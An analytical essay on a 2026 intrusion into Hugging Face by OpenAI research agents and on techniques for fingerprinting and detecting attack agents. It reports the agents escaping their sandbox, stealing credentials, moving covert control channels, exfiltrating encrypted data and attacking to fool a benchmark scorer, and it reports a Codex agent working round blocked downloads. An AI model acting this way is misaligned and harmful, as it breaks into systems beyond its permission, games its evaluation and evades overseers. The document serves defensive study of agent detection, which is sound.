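Defenders could not have identified the intruder as an AI from its techniques. The biggest jump in access came from an ordinary mistake by Hugging Face, which had given a shared service account administrator rights on several clusters. The agents stole that account's credential. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces Hugging Face's view that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws.

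### How Hugging Face rebuilt the log

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its team mapped the agents' logs from the Modal-hosted machine to individual commands and matched them with records from the company's servers and API. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. The daily figures come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze.

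| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a control channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through the clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

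The agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, so most of the 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July (28% of the total) must have happened elsewhere. Hugging Face would have had little trace of those actions without the agents' logs.

Hugging Face told Fortune that most of the actions failed and went nowhere, which means more than 8,800 did. That figure may include actions that worked but led nowhere, such as listing an empty folder, so it isn't an exact count of failures. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, Hatagale counts only 56 actions that copied data out, or 0.3% of the total.

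Much of the log was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed, split and encrypted what they sent. The responders tried Claude models, but the models' safeguards blocked a large part of the work because they treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The team then recovered the encryption scheme and key by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own hardware. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets in them. Encoding would also make counts of tools or failure pivots unreliable, because an analyst can't tell which tool an encoded command starts.

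The log is still only a sample of the agents' actions. It covers those that Hugging Face could recover from one outside machine, and not all of the agents' actions went through that machine.

### Chaining, adaptation and checks in the record

The agents used Hugging Face's dataset service as a loop much like the one inside a harness. An agent uploaded a malicious dataset, a production worker processed it, and the result went into another dataset that the agents controlled. An agent then read the result through Hugging Face's public API and used it to design the next upload.

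A different agent often carried out the next step in the chain. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the message board, where other agents picked them up and used them. The next day, agents also posted a credential from Hugging Face's production environment, and a separate run used it to obtain cloud storage credentials. No single session contained the whole chain, so a defender who scored each session separately would have seen only fragments, some with no obvious beginning. Linking sessions, which Park and colleagues work on, would have mattered more here than judging any one of them.

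The clearest adaptation is the switch to local files after the software blocked a request to a remote cloud address. The error message gave the reason for the block, which was that the address was not a Hugging Face path, and the switch avoided that obstacle.

Other adaptations are harder to interpret. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that when looking up an internet address by name caused trouble, the agent rewrote part of its own program to use a fixed address. That looks like a response to a specific error, although a programmer could have foreseen the problem. The agents also moved their control channel between more than 100 single-use addresses, text-sharing sites and public datasets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the agent as switching to another channel whenever one failed. But the agents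 had designed a message format that worked on all of these channels, so an ordinary program may have made some of the switches without consulting a model.

The agents also checked their access often. The first command on the Modal-hosted machine included an identity check. One agent confirmed that a flaw would let it run commands on a Hugging Face worker but didn't run any, and an agent exploited the flaw soon afterwards. When an agent in another run obtained the cloud storage credentials, it reported on the message board that they were valid and said which storage they gave access to. Sharing findings on the board may have encouraged this checking, since one bad credential could have wasted the time of hundreds of agents.

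The most discussed checks are dry-run requests, which only simulate an action. Hatagale reports that the agents set the dry-run option on every destructive request to the cloud API. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also treats the option as a sign of reconnaissance, not sabotage.

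That seems right for the dry-run requests, but it doesn't show that the agents were restrained in general. Hatagale adds that Hugging Face's access rules denied every real change, which implies that the agents attempted some. On other systems, where the rules were looser, OpenAI says the agents created containers with access to the underlying machine and modified a private code repository. The dry-run requests are good evidence that an intruder was checking its permissions, but weak evidence of what it would have done with them.

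Timing would have been a confusing guide to whether AI agents were carrying out the attack. On 11 July, the recovered actions averaged one every 11 seconds, slower than the 6.6 seconds estimated earlier for a single Codex step, even though hundreds of agents joined the attack that day. Gaps in the log and uneven activity probably explain most of the slower pace. One of the agents also wrote a control program for the captured workers that fetched new commands every five seconds. A single worker running it all day would have made 17,280 evenly spaced requests. Anyone who measured only those requests would have correctly concluded that a script sent them.

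### The tells that responders named

Elastic lists six behaviours that Hugging Face's responders thought looked more like an autonomous loop than a careful human operator. Elastic suggests causes for some of them, and OpenAI's later report makes it possible to test or extend these explanations.

**Agents repeated actions that had already succeeded**, which appears in the logs as the same command twice within seconds. Elastic suggests parallel workers or lost context as explanations, and both were present. OpenAI describes agents in separate runs reproducing the same file-reading technique, and Hugging Face found that each short-lived sandbox started from scratch, so the agents had to rebuild their tools. Duplicates seconds apart fit parallel agents better, because an agent that had forgotten a result would more likely repeat the action later.

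A single harmless agent can do this too. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a company's data assistant, running on GLM-5.2, that repeated a successful database query 113 times in one task and 254 times in another. In one of these tasks, the tool returned only a preview of 20 rows, and the model kept rerunning the query to try to get the rest. Repeating a successful action is therefore a reasonable sign that no person is choosing each step, but it isn't a sign of an attack, and many scripts do it too.

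**Skilled moves followed by malformed or pointless commands** can indicate an AI agent. Elastic gives the example of a working exploit followed by a syntax error, which it attributes to an agent that has lost context. An agent could also have copied a sophisticated exploit from the message board and then written a worse command itself. Neighbouring lines in the log may also have come from different agents, or even different models. A person who pastes in a public exploit can show the same drop in quality, so the pattern is stronger evidence of an AI agent when it recurs throughout a session.

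The responders described using a company's production systems to solve benchmark exercises as a route no human would choose. OpenAI gives a stranger example. In one run, the AI got a public screenshot service to open a page that requested data from outside APIs, including Hugging Face's, then used text recognition to extract the data from the screenshot.

This route would make no sense for anyone with a normal internet connection, but the sandbox couldn't make such requests directly. A person under the same restrictions might have done the same. Hugging Face couldn't see those restrictions, and presumably saw only requests from the screenshot service's browser. An inefficient route may therefore be better evidence of where an attacker is working from than of whether the attacker is human.

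Benchmark task names and references to scores appeared in the agents' searches and traces, probably because the prompt contained the goal and the models reused its vocabulary when they searched. These strings were the best clue to what the intruders wanted, but a weaker clue to whether they were AI agents, because a person looking for the same benchmark material would also have searched for its name. The strings may have led to Hugging Face's early guess that it was dealing with a security-research harness, although the company didn't give its reason in its first disclosure.

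Elastic doesn't explain the large amounts of hallucinated or incoherent input. A model that runs for hours without a person replying may invent instructions or carry on from a misunderstanding, then send the resulting text to whatever service it is using. Some of the input could also have been encoded data. The agents published results to public Hugging Face repositories for other runs to use, and these would have looked like gibberish to anyone without the key. Security testers also send random input to software to find flaws, so incoherent input alone is weak evidence of an AI attacker.

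**Careless handling of keys.** The agents encrypted their data but left the key scattered through their own logs, which allowed the responders to decode it. They probably did this partly for a practical reason, since new sandboxes started empty and an agent had to be able to find the key again or pass it to others. The agents also seem to have made little effort to hide from human investigators. OpenAI found that the models tried to deceive the automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

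The six tells are less conclusive than their number suggests. Parallel agents and constant restarts could explain the repeats, the malformed commands and the exposed key, so these three partly reflect the same set-up. Two more, the benchmark strings and the strange use of production systems, come from the unusual goal. An agent working alone for a thief might show neither, and how long the others keep appearing depends on future models and harnesses.

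### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, but apparently not by recognising that the attacker was an AI. In its first disclosure, it said that it uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts, and that several correlated signals flagged the compromise. These signals came from its monitoring of running software and its central system for security events.

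Secondary accounts disagree about why the response took so long. noze says nobody connected the signals during the attack. Hatagale says the system did connect them but never raised the alert's priority or paged the on-call team. Hugging Face's first disclosure fits Hatagale's version better, since the company credited correlation with the discovery and listed faster paging among the improvements. The two busiest days also fell on a weekend. The recovered actions stop on Monday afternoon, after the security team cut the intruders' network access.

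None of these accounts describes the six tells as helping to detect the intrusion. Several of the tells are visible only in detailed command logs, and Hugging Face obtained the agents' logs while it was already responding. Responders seem to have recognised the tells afterwards. The tells may have helped persuade Hugging Face that an agent was responsible, but the disclosure of 16 July mentions other features: many thousands of actions, a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and a control channel that kept moving between public services. Elastic itself advises building alerts mainly on outcomes, such as credential theft.

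OpenAI missed a better chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged port scanning inside OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network, but they decided they didn't need to stop the run. They misjudged the danger even though they knew that agents were acting and whose agents they were. The alert that finally led to the discovery came on 19 July, when the tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls.

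### What the behaviour did not reveal

Hugging Face correctly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not identify the kind of model behind it. OpenAI had been running its own models with deliberately reduced safeguards, and one of them was a prototype that few people outside the company could have known about. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

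The intruder's behaviour also showed little about how many actors there were. Even the 27 July timeline describes the intruder as a single agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models. A month later, Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's internal records to estimate that there were 700 agents.

The two companies connected their investigations through identifiers, such as credentials and a hostname, rather than the attacker's behaviour. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname, which belonged to the Artifactory server. In its report, OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found this name or whether it was recognisable as OpenAI's, but the hostname was a far more direct lead than the pattern of commands.

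The five-day delay between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's could have had serious consequences, because during that time the public had no evidence ruling out a Chinese company's model as the attacker. Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same intrusion by such a model would have caused an international crisis.

### The disputed motive

Hugging Face inferred in its timeline that the agents realised it might host ExploitGym's solutions and broke in to steal them. The main evidence is that the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets connected with ExploitGym and an older benchmark, CyberGym. Copies of the timeline describe these datasets differently. The extracts from skybrian describe them as containing challenge solutions, whereas the version that Schneier quoted on 3 August says only that their names and files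 suggest a connection.

After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without exploiting the intended flaw. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

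The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares the competing accounts, OpenAI reports that most of the agents already held the correct flag and that the scorer never checked their method. On that account, they attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that the scorer did not perform.

Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on this question because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, while Hugging Face had to work backwards from commands and files. They conclude cautiously that learning about the scorer "seems to have been a more important motivation" than finding legitimate solutions. Hundreds of agents took part, and some may well have wanted the answers. OpenAI's August technical report still describes the models as trying to steal solutions.

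The two motives would have looked almost the same to Hugging Face. Either way, the agents would have searched for the benchmark by name, broken into the systems that might hold it and downloaded the related datasets. Hugging Face correctly inferred from this that the benchmark was the target. The difference might have become visible only after the download, when agents looking for clues about a scorer would have had reason to keep searching even though they had the answers. Activity fell on 12 July, but a victim would have seen only that the attack was slowing down. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the end of many agents' runs and partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer.

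## Fingerprinting the model and harness behind an attack

Inferring which model or harness produced a set of actions, which Hugging Face could not do from behaviour alone, is called fingerprinting.

Unit 42 identified DeepSeek and Hermes Agent from exposed files, which also showed that the operator had configured Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, along with several other Chinese models. The owners of the targeted systems could not have known any of this. Fingerprinting is meant to recover some of it from what the target can observe.

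### Passive fingerprinting

In passive fingerprinting, the investigator watches an agent do a task that someone else gave it. In active fingerprinting, the investigator chooses the questions or tasks. A customer who suspects that an AI service has secretly switched models can use active fingerprinting, but the victim of an attack usually can't, because the agent takes its instructions from its operator.

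Trace, a method that Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay published in May 2026, has the highest reported accuracy for passively fingerprinting attack agents. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Trace examines the shell commands an agent runs on a honeypot. It identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, choosing among seven models.

The test conditions were favourable in several ways. Each family had only one model, so Trace never had to distinguish models from the same family or recognise a new model from a known family. All the sessions used the same task in a single scenario, similar to a capture-the-flag exercise. Trace may have learned how each model solves that particular puzzle, which could be less useful on a different machine. The training and test sessions also came from the same pool, and each test session was produced by one of the seven known models, whereas a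 real victim may face an unknown model with an unknown goal.

A fixed list of candidates makes it much easier to identify the model behind a browsing agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and checked whether a classifier could tell that its sessions came from none of the known models. The AUC was above 0.6 for most models (guessing gives 0.5) and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84. But Seed-2.0-Lite, which had the 96% score when it was on the list, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, so a model that is easy to recognise when it is on the list can still be mistaken for another when it isn't.

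### How models differ in checking and repair

Active tests give good evidence that models differ in how they check their work and recover from failures. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in three coding harnesses with a method called LIDAR. The agents did three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One task tests whether the agent checks its edit, another can include a temporary test failure, and the third can include an outdated test that conflicts with the instructions. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with stored examples.

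In one round of the checking task, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied without checking it. Kimi K2.7 reread the file before replying, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. One run per model is weak evidence, but across the whole experiment LIDAR identified the correct model in 91 to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. No single behaviour was decisive, since accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points without the checking task, 3 without the failure task and 7 without the conflict task.

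Here too, LIDAR was less accurate when the tests included models missing from the stored examples. It correctly identified 71 to 76% of the samples from known models and wrongly attributed 12 to 15% of those from unknown models to a known one.

The order in which a model attempts repairs after a failure can also help identify it. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked six models to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool call, which caused some calls to fail, and recorded how each model tried to fix the problem. They identified the model with 96% accuracy from the sequence of repairs, compared with 77% from repair counts alone.

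The clearest example is a pair of Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their first failures distinguished them no better than guessing, but their repair sequences separated them 93% of the time. The smaller model often cut the string short and failed again, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting. This supports recording failure pivots in order, as Park and colleagues do. However, all six models are old, the harness never changed, and the 96% figure combines evidence from 50 strings, compared with 65% accuracy from one string.

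Neither method would work as it stands for the victim of an attack, because both require the investigator to choose the agent's tasks. LIDAR also reads the agent's messages and needs stored examples from the same harness.

### Shibboleth traps

The owner of a honeypot can decide what an attack agent must do to get something it is looking for, even though the owner can't give it a task. Pasquini and colleagues use this control to build decoy services that they call shibboleth traps. The name comes from a story in the Book of Judges in which the pronunciation of a word reveals where the speaker is from.

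Their main example is a fake server that hands out passwords and keys for electricity substations. It uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A visitor must name the model it runs before opening a session. To get the keys, it must then write an entry for the operator's log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Real companies require similar paperwork, so the requests look normal.

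Two other traps are designed to get names from visitors. One imitates an internal desk for approving changes and uses A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The other is an SSH server that blocks certain commands until the visitor names its model and harness. A fourth trap examines only how the harness behaves, without requesting any information.

### How much one answer reveals

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where a visitor supplies an input a gate. A login form is a gate that takes a username and password. Some gates reveal more than others, and they define a gate's discriminative power as

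δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))]

Here A_c and A_c′ are two different configurations, each a model together with its harness, and g(A_c) is the probability distribution of the inputs that A_c supplies at gate g. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. E is the average over all pairs of different configurations. δ is 0 if every configuration has the same distribution of inputs, and 1 if their inputs never overlap, in which case a single input identifies the configuration.

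Suppose a gate asks for a change record and the defender notes only how the record begins. These are invented probabilities for three configurations:

| Opening of the record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date or ticket number | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A sentence about the purpose | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The distance between A and B is ½(0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.7. The distance between A and C is ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1, and the distance between B and C is ½(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6. The discriminative power is the average of the three distances, or about 0.47.

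If two configurations are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess after one answer is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. That is 85% for A and B but only 55% for A and C, so a gate with a decent average can still be nearly useless for a particular pair. The defender would need more text or a different gate to tell A from C.

Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a real gate that accepts free text, because an agent could write too many things. Pasquini and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 design the traps and ran simulated attacks on them. Another AI agent then used the unlabelled records to try to tell the attackers apart. The researchers also interviewed the attacking agents afterwards, asking among other things whether the service had looked like a honeypot, and used the answers to improve the next version.

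### Declared names

Attack agents readily name their own model, but they often also give other names. Across the three traps that prompted for a model name, agents gave a name more than once in 80% of runs and gave at least one false name in 32%. Most false names were retired models or placeholders. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because that name is common in training data.

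In one run, Grok 4.6 first identified itself as GPT-4o. A few minutes later it identified itself correctly, once, then tried other names. It made 123 attempts to open a session in total, using 69 different strings, and was identifying itself as GPT-4o again by the end.

The defender therefore needs a rule for choosing among the names. Pasquini and colleagues take the first one that has the right format, refers to a real model and isn't on a list of common false answers. This rule picked the correct model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given. The traps also reject names on the list, which pushes the agent to try again. However, the rule would not identify the model correctly if the attacker really was running one on the list.

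Declared names can reveal models that the defender has never studied. In a small public deployment, a trap recorded what appeared to be DeepSeek V4.1 running in a harness called DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the experiments. In a real attack, though, the defender usually cannot confirm the name.

### Comparing the writing with stored samples

When an agent gives no usable name, the method uses the agent's writing instead. The classifier breaks each text into overlapping sequences of two to five characters within words. For example, "deploy" contains "de", "ep", "dep" and "ploy". A sequence gets more weight if it is frequent in the text and less if it appears in most texts. The session's fingerprint, f, is a long list of each sequence's average weight across everything the agent wrote in that session.

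For each known model, the defender runs a few simulated attacks on the same trap and averages their fingerprints into a template, T_m. The classifier then picks the model m with the highest value of

cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

where cos is the cosine similarity and μ is the average of all the stored fingerprints. Subtracting μ matters because every visitor to this trap has to write about deployments and rollbacks, so the raw fingerprints all look alike. After the subtraction, the comparison depends on how a text differs from the typical one. If one model uses "confirmed" more than most and "verified" less, a session with the same habit moves closer to that model's template.

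More complicated classifiers performed no better and handled new models less well. Adding a model to this classifier takes only a few simulated attacks and no retraining. But it always returns one of the models it has templates for, so it would label an unfamiliar model as its closest match. Pasquini and colleagues report no test of how often it could flag a model as unknown. LIDAR is meant to flag unknown models.

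### Results for 15 models

The experiments covered 15 models, mostly in the Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode harnesses. Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. Few of the models were proprietary, because the most capable ones tend to refuse attack tasks. For each trap, Pasquini and colleagues ran six simulated attacks per pairing of model and harness. Each attack had one of seven goals, such as collecting credentials or keeping access after a password change, worded in one of five ways.

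| Trap | Declared name alone | Writing alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| A2A change desk | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not measured | Not measured |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The ranges cover tests where the classifier had seen the models, tasks and harnesses before, tests with an unfamiliar task, and tests with an unfamiliar harness.

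The combined score comes almost entirely from agents giving their real names. Adding the writing raises accuracy by only two or three percentage points. Writing alone is still five to eight times better than guessing, and the correct model ranked in the top three in 54 to 78% of runs. Writing can therefore help narrow the field, but it is too weak to identify a model with confidence.

The writing classifier lost little accuracy on unfamiliar harnesses, falling from 45% to 41% on the MCP trap and from 54% to 51% on the A2A trap. For Lugoloobi and colleagues' browsing agents, a change of harness lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. The difference probably arises because the harness controls much of an agent's timing and clicking but has less influence on its choice of words. Unfamiliar tasks caused a larger drop on the MCP trap, to 36%, and no drop on the A2A trap.

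Combined accuracy also varied by model, from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok 4.6. The writing classifier improved accuracy most for Hy3 because Hy3's output was the least likely to include the model's true name.

### How a harness reveals itself

Since the harness barely affects an agent's writing, the fourth trap tests for technical side effects of how the harness runs the agent. The trap imitates a system that installs software on a group of servers. Its log exposes three credentials, and the visitor needs only one of them to continue.

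Some harnesses hide part of a password or key before passing a tool's output to the model. An agent that tries to log in with the shortened version reveals that its harness did this. The harnesses treat the three credentials differently:

| Leaked credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole |
| Two-part token | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
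| Three-part token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole |

If a visitor sends the whole two-part token, the defender can rule out Hermes Agent. A whole three-part token rules out OpenClaw as well. A shortened credential is even more informative, because harnesses shorten credentials in different ways. Hermes Agent, for instance, keeps the first six and last four characters of a token.

The trap also measures the harness's time limits by waiting 150 seconds before answering one request. Some harnesses stop a command that runs too long, so the connection closes at a predictable moment. Others leave the command running and let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the old one is still open. If neither happens, the harness probably has a limit longer than 150 seconds.

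The way a harness schedules tool calls can also help identify it. The trap includes instructions to check each failed server, and each check takes a second or two to return a response. When a model issues four checks in one step, some harnesses run them in parallel and others run them one after another. Overlapping requests suggest a harness that runs them in parallel.

Each of these observations could have come from a set of harnesses, and the defender keeps only the harnesses that appear in every set. The rules for matching observations to harnesses come from the default settings of about 20 harnesses, so they can suggest a harness that was not in the experiments. Some observations are less certain evidence of the harness because the model can produce the same effect, for example by setting its own time limit or requesting only one check at a time.

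The method identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy was 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code. The most reliable observations identified the harness in 44% of runs and were never wrong. Less certain observations correctly identified it in about another 47%. Half of the six failures were sessions with only four to six requests, which gave the trap little data.

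Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of that model from those of the harness. Attackers may also use private harnesses, as GTG-1002 did. The rules might then exclude the well-known harnesses without identifying the one the attacker used.

### When an agent gives a false name

A declared name is useful only if it is true, so Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false one. They used the A2A trap, a single task and three false names, each taken from a real model outside the 15.

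| Method | No instruction to lie | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing | 81% | 77% |

The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%. The combined method fell to 8% as well, because it accepts any valid name without checking the writing. But the instruction barely changed how the agents wrote.

The 77% figure is probably too high for a real attack. On the same trap in the main experiment, identification from writing alone was correct only 51 to 54% of the time. The false-name test used fewer models and a single task, and the classifier already had templates for every model, harness and task in the test. The comparison between 81% and 77% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both come from the same set-up.

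Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a declared name only if the defender has a template for that model. This rule raised accuracy in the false-name runs from 8% to 79% and left it at 100% in the honest runs. It worked because the defender had no template for any of the three false names, so it would miss a false name for which the defender did have a template. A cautious defender could compare every declared name with the writing and treat a clear mismatch as a reason to doubt both.

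### Comparison with prompt injection

Pasquini and colleagues also compared their gate with prompt injection, which the Palisade honeypot relied on, as a way to obtain a model's name. Five models attacked different versions of the MCP trap three times each. One version had the usual gate. Two others replaced it with a published prompt injection that asked the agent to send its model name to a particular address, and one of these called the agent by the wrong name.

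The gate obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injections in none of 30. The agents responded to the injections by sending 27 messages to the address, but these were empty, contained a placeholder or repeated the wrong name from the injection.

The injections also made the agents suspicious. The researchers analysed this only in runs where the agent hadn't noticed the word "trap" in the lab machine's name. Every agent that met an injection recognised it during the attack, and in 12 of 21 runs the agent then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of it. No agent treated the gate's request for a name as hostile during the attack, but in 2 of 9 runs the agent called it suspicious when interviewed afterwards.

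The gate is clearly better than this injection at identifying the attacking model. The result doesn't rule out a better injection, because the researchers tested only one published wording and did not try to improve it. Injections can still help detect agents, since even a reply with a false model name can reveal an agent.

### Agents compared only with other agents

None of these methods for fingerprinting attack agents has been tested for whether it can distinguish agents from people. AI agents produced every session in the Shibboleth experiments, and Trace chooses among seven models. LIDAR, AgentTrace and the classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues built all assume that the system is an agent.

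This matters most for the writing classifier, which would return the model with the closest style even if a person wrote the change record. If a person asked a chatbot to write it, the record would carry a genuine model fingerprint even though the person chose every step of the intrusion. People could also enter a model's name only because the form required one.

Studies of harmless browsing have compared agents with people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six browsing agents with people and ordinary web crawlers on a test site. Its classifier combined the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, request headers, and behaviour such as mouse movement. It separated all the groups with 100% accuracy, but its F1 score was just over 60% when it had only three requests. Claude and Gemini sent almost identical requests but differed in how they used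 the mouse and keyboard. In the FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues also separated browsing agents from students almost perfectly.

These results don't fill the gap for intrusions. The people in both studies were following instructions on a test website, and much of the evidence came from mouse and keyboard behaviour that logs of an intrusion over SSH would not contain.

Some of the harness clues might help to detect agents as well as identify them. A person who copied a token from the trap's log would have the whole string, so a login attempt using a token shortened in Hermes Agent's format is hard to explain unless a harness processed it. That could be strong evidence of an agent, but someone would need to test how often people and scripts produce anything similar in the same trap.

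## False alarms: benign agents, assisted humans and rare events

A trap that detects an agent can't show that the agent is hostile, and most agents aren't. Many companies run coding agents on computers that also have intrusion detection software, so the software's alerts give some idea of how often harmless agents look like intruders.

The most useful data comes from *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) by Sophos, a security company whose software monitors the behaviour of programs on its customers' computers. The analysis covers seven days of activity on Windows machines in June, and looks at cases where coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor triggered rules that Sophos had designed to catch attackers.

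### Coding agents that trigger intruder alarms

Some of these rules block an action, while others only record it. Counted by machines affected, 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules involved credential access and 28.8% involved execution, ATT&CK's term for running code. Hits on the record-only rules mostly involved evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), which normally means communication between an attacker and the machines they have taken over.

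The most common credential alarm went off when a program decrypted data that a web browser had stored. In one example, Claude Code was using an add-on called GStack to operate a browser, and the add-on decrypted the data as part of that job. In another, Claude closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's saved credentials, and listed the entries in the Windows credential store. The user had started Claude with an option that turns off permission prompts. Sophos says listing the stored credentials would have been enough to bring in a human analyst.

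The percentages are shares of the alarms, so they don't show how often a harmless agent triggers one. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines on which agents ran without any alarm, which would be needed to work that out. It describes the analysis as a first pass and says the shift in what its rules catch "is not large yet". Sophos also had to judge from context whether the activity was harmless, and it couldn't confirm why Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder.

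According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, more than 10% of sessions by AI fetchers, which retrieve pages for users, trigger rules for malicious bots, as do nearly 9% of sessions by AI crawlers. These rates cover only AI clients that identify themselves or that a website can otherwise detect, and some of the flagged sessions may have been malicious.

Sophos' clearest example involves adaptation. Codex was trying to download the Python installer from Python's official website. It used a Windows certificate tool that can also download files, and Sophos blocked the attempt. One second later, Codex tried again, saving the file to a different location. About ten minutes later, it tried several more variations, then switched to another built-in Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked. Attackers like both tools because they are already on the machine.

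Codex first changed a parameter and then changed tools, as an attack agent might. Sophos comments that this kind of pivot used to separate an active attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely. Changing approach after a failure is therefore still evidence that a model is choosing the steps, but on a developer's computer it is almost no help in judging whether the activity is an attack. The download address was much more useful for that.

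An agent can also start with a harmless task and end up attacking something, so knowing that its task is legitimate doesn't guarantee that its next step will be. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three such cases from May and June 2026. The agents were apparently collecting ordinary data from a university library, a US statistics site and an Australian government health agency. When normal retrieval failed, they tried to exploit the websites. The attempts were small, and none seems to have succeeded.

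### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small organisation whose systems produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

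Attack agents on the public internet have been much rarer than that. The Palisade honeypot, which planted instructions for language models to follow, recorded 8 potential agents in 8,130,731 interactions. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that these were the only agents and that each interaction was a separate session. A detector with 99% sensitivity (it catches 99% of agents) and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce:

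- true alarms: 0.99 × 8 ≈ 8
- false alarms: 0.001 × 8,130,723 ≈ 8,131

An analyst would have to check about a thousand alarms to find one agent. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be correct.

The true base rate is uncertain. Reworr and Volkov counted interactions, and one session can contain many of them. With ten interactions per session, there would be about 813 false alarms instead of 8,131, still roughly a hundred for each real agent. Their honeypot also missed any agent that ignored its instructions, and attack agents have probably become more common since the data was collected in 2024 and early 2025. But even if they were a hundred times as common, about nine in ten alarms would be false, assuming the original 8,131 false alarms.

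A defender can try to do better by combining several indicators. The likelihood ratio of an indicator is how many times more probable it is with an agent than without one. If the indicators are independent, the calculation is

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose tool chaining, quick corrections and verification steps each have a likelihood ratio of 20. The figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ratios in intrusions.

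| Base rate | After one indicator | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 8,130,731 | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% | 89% |

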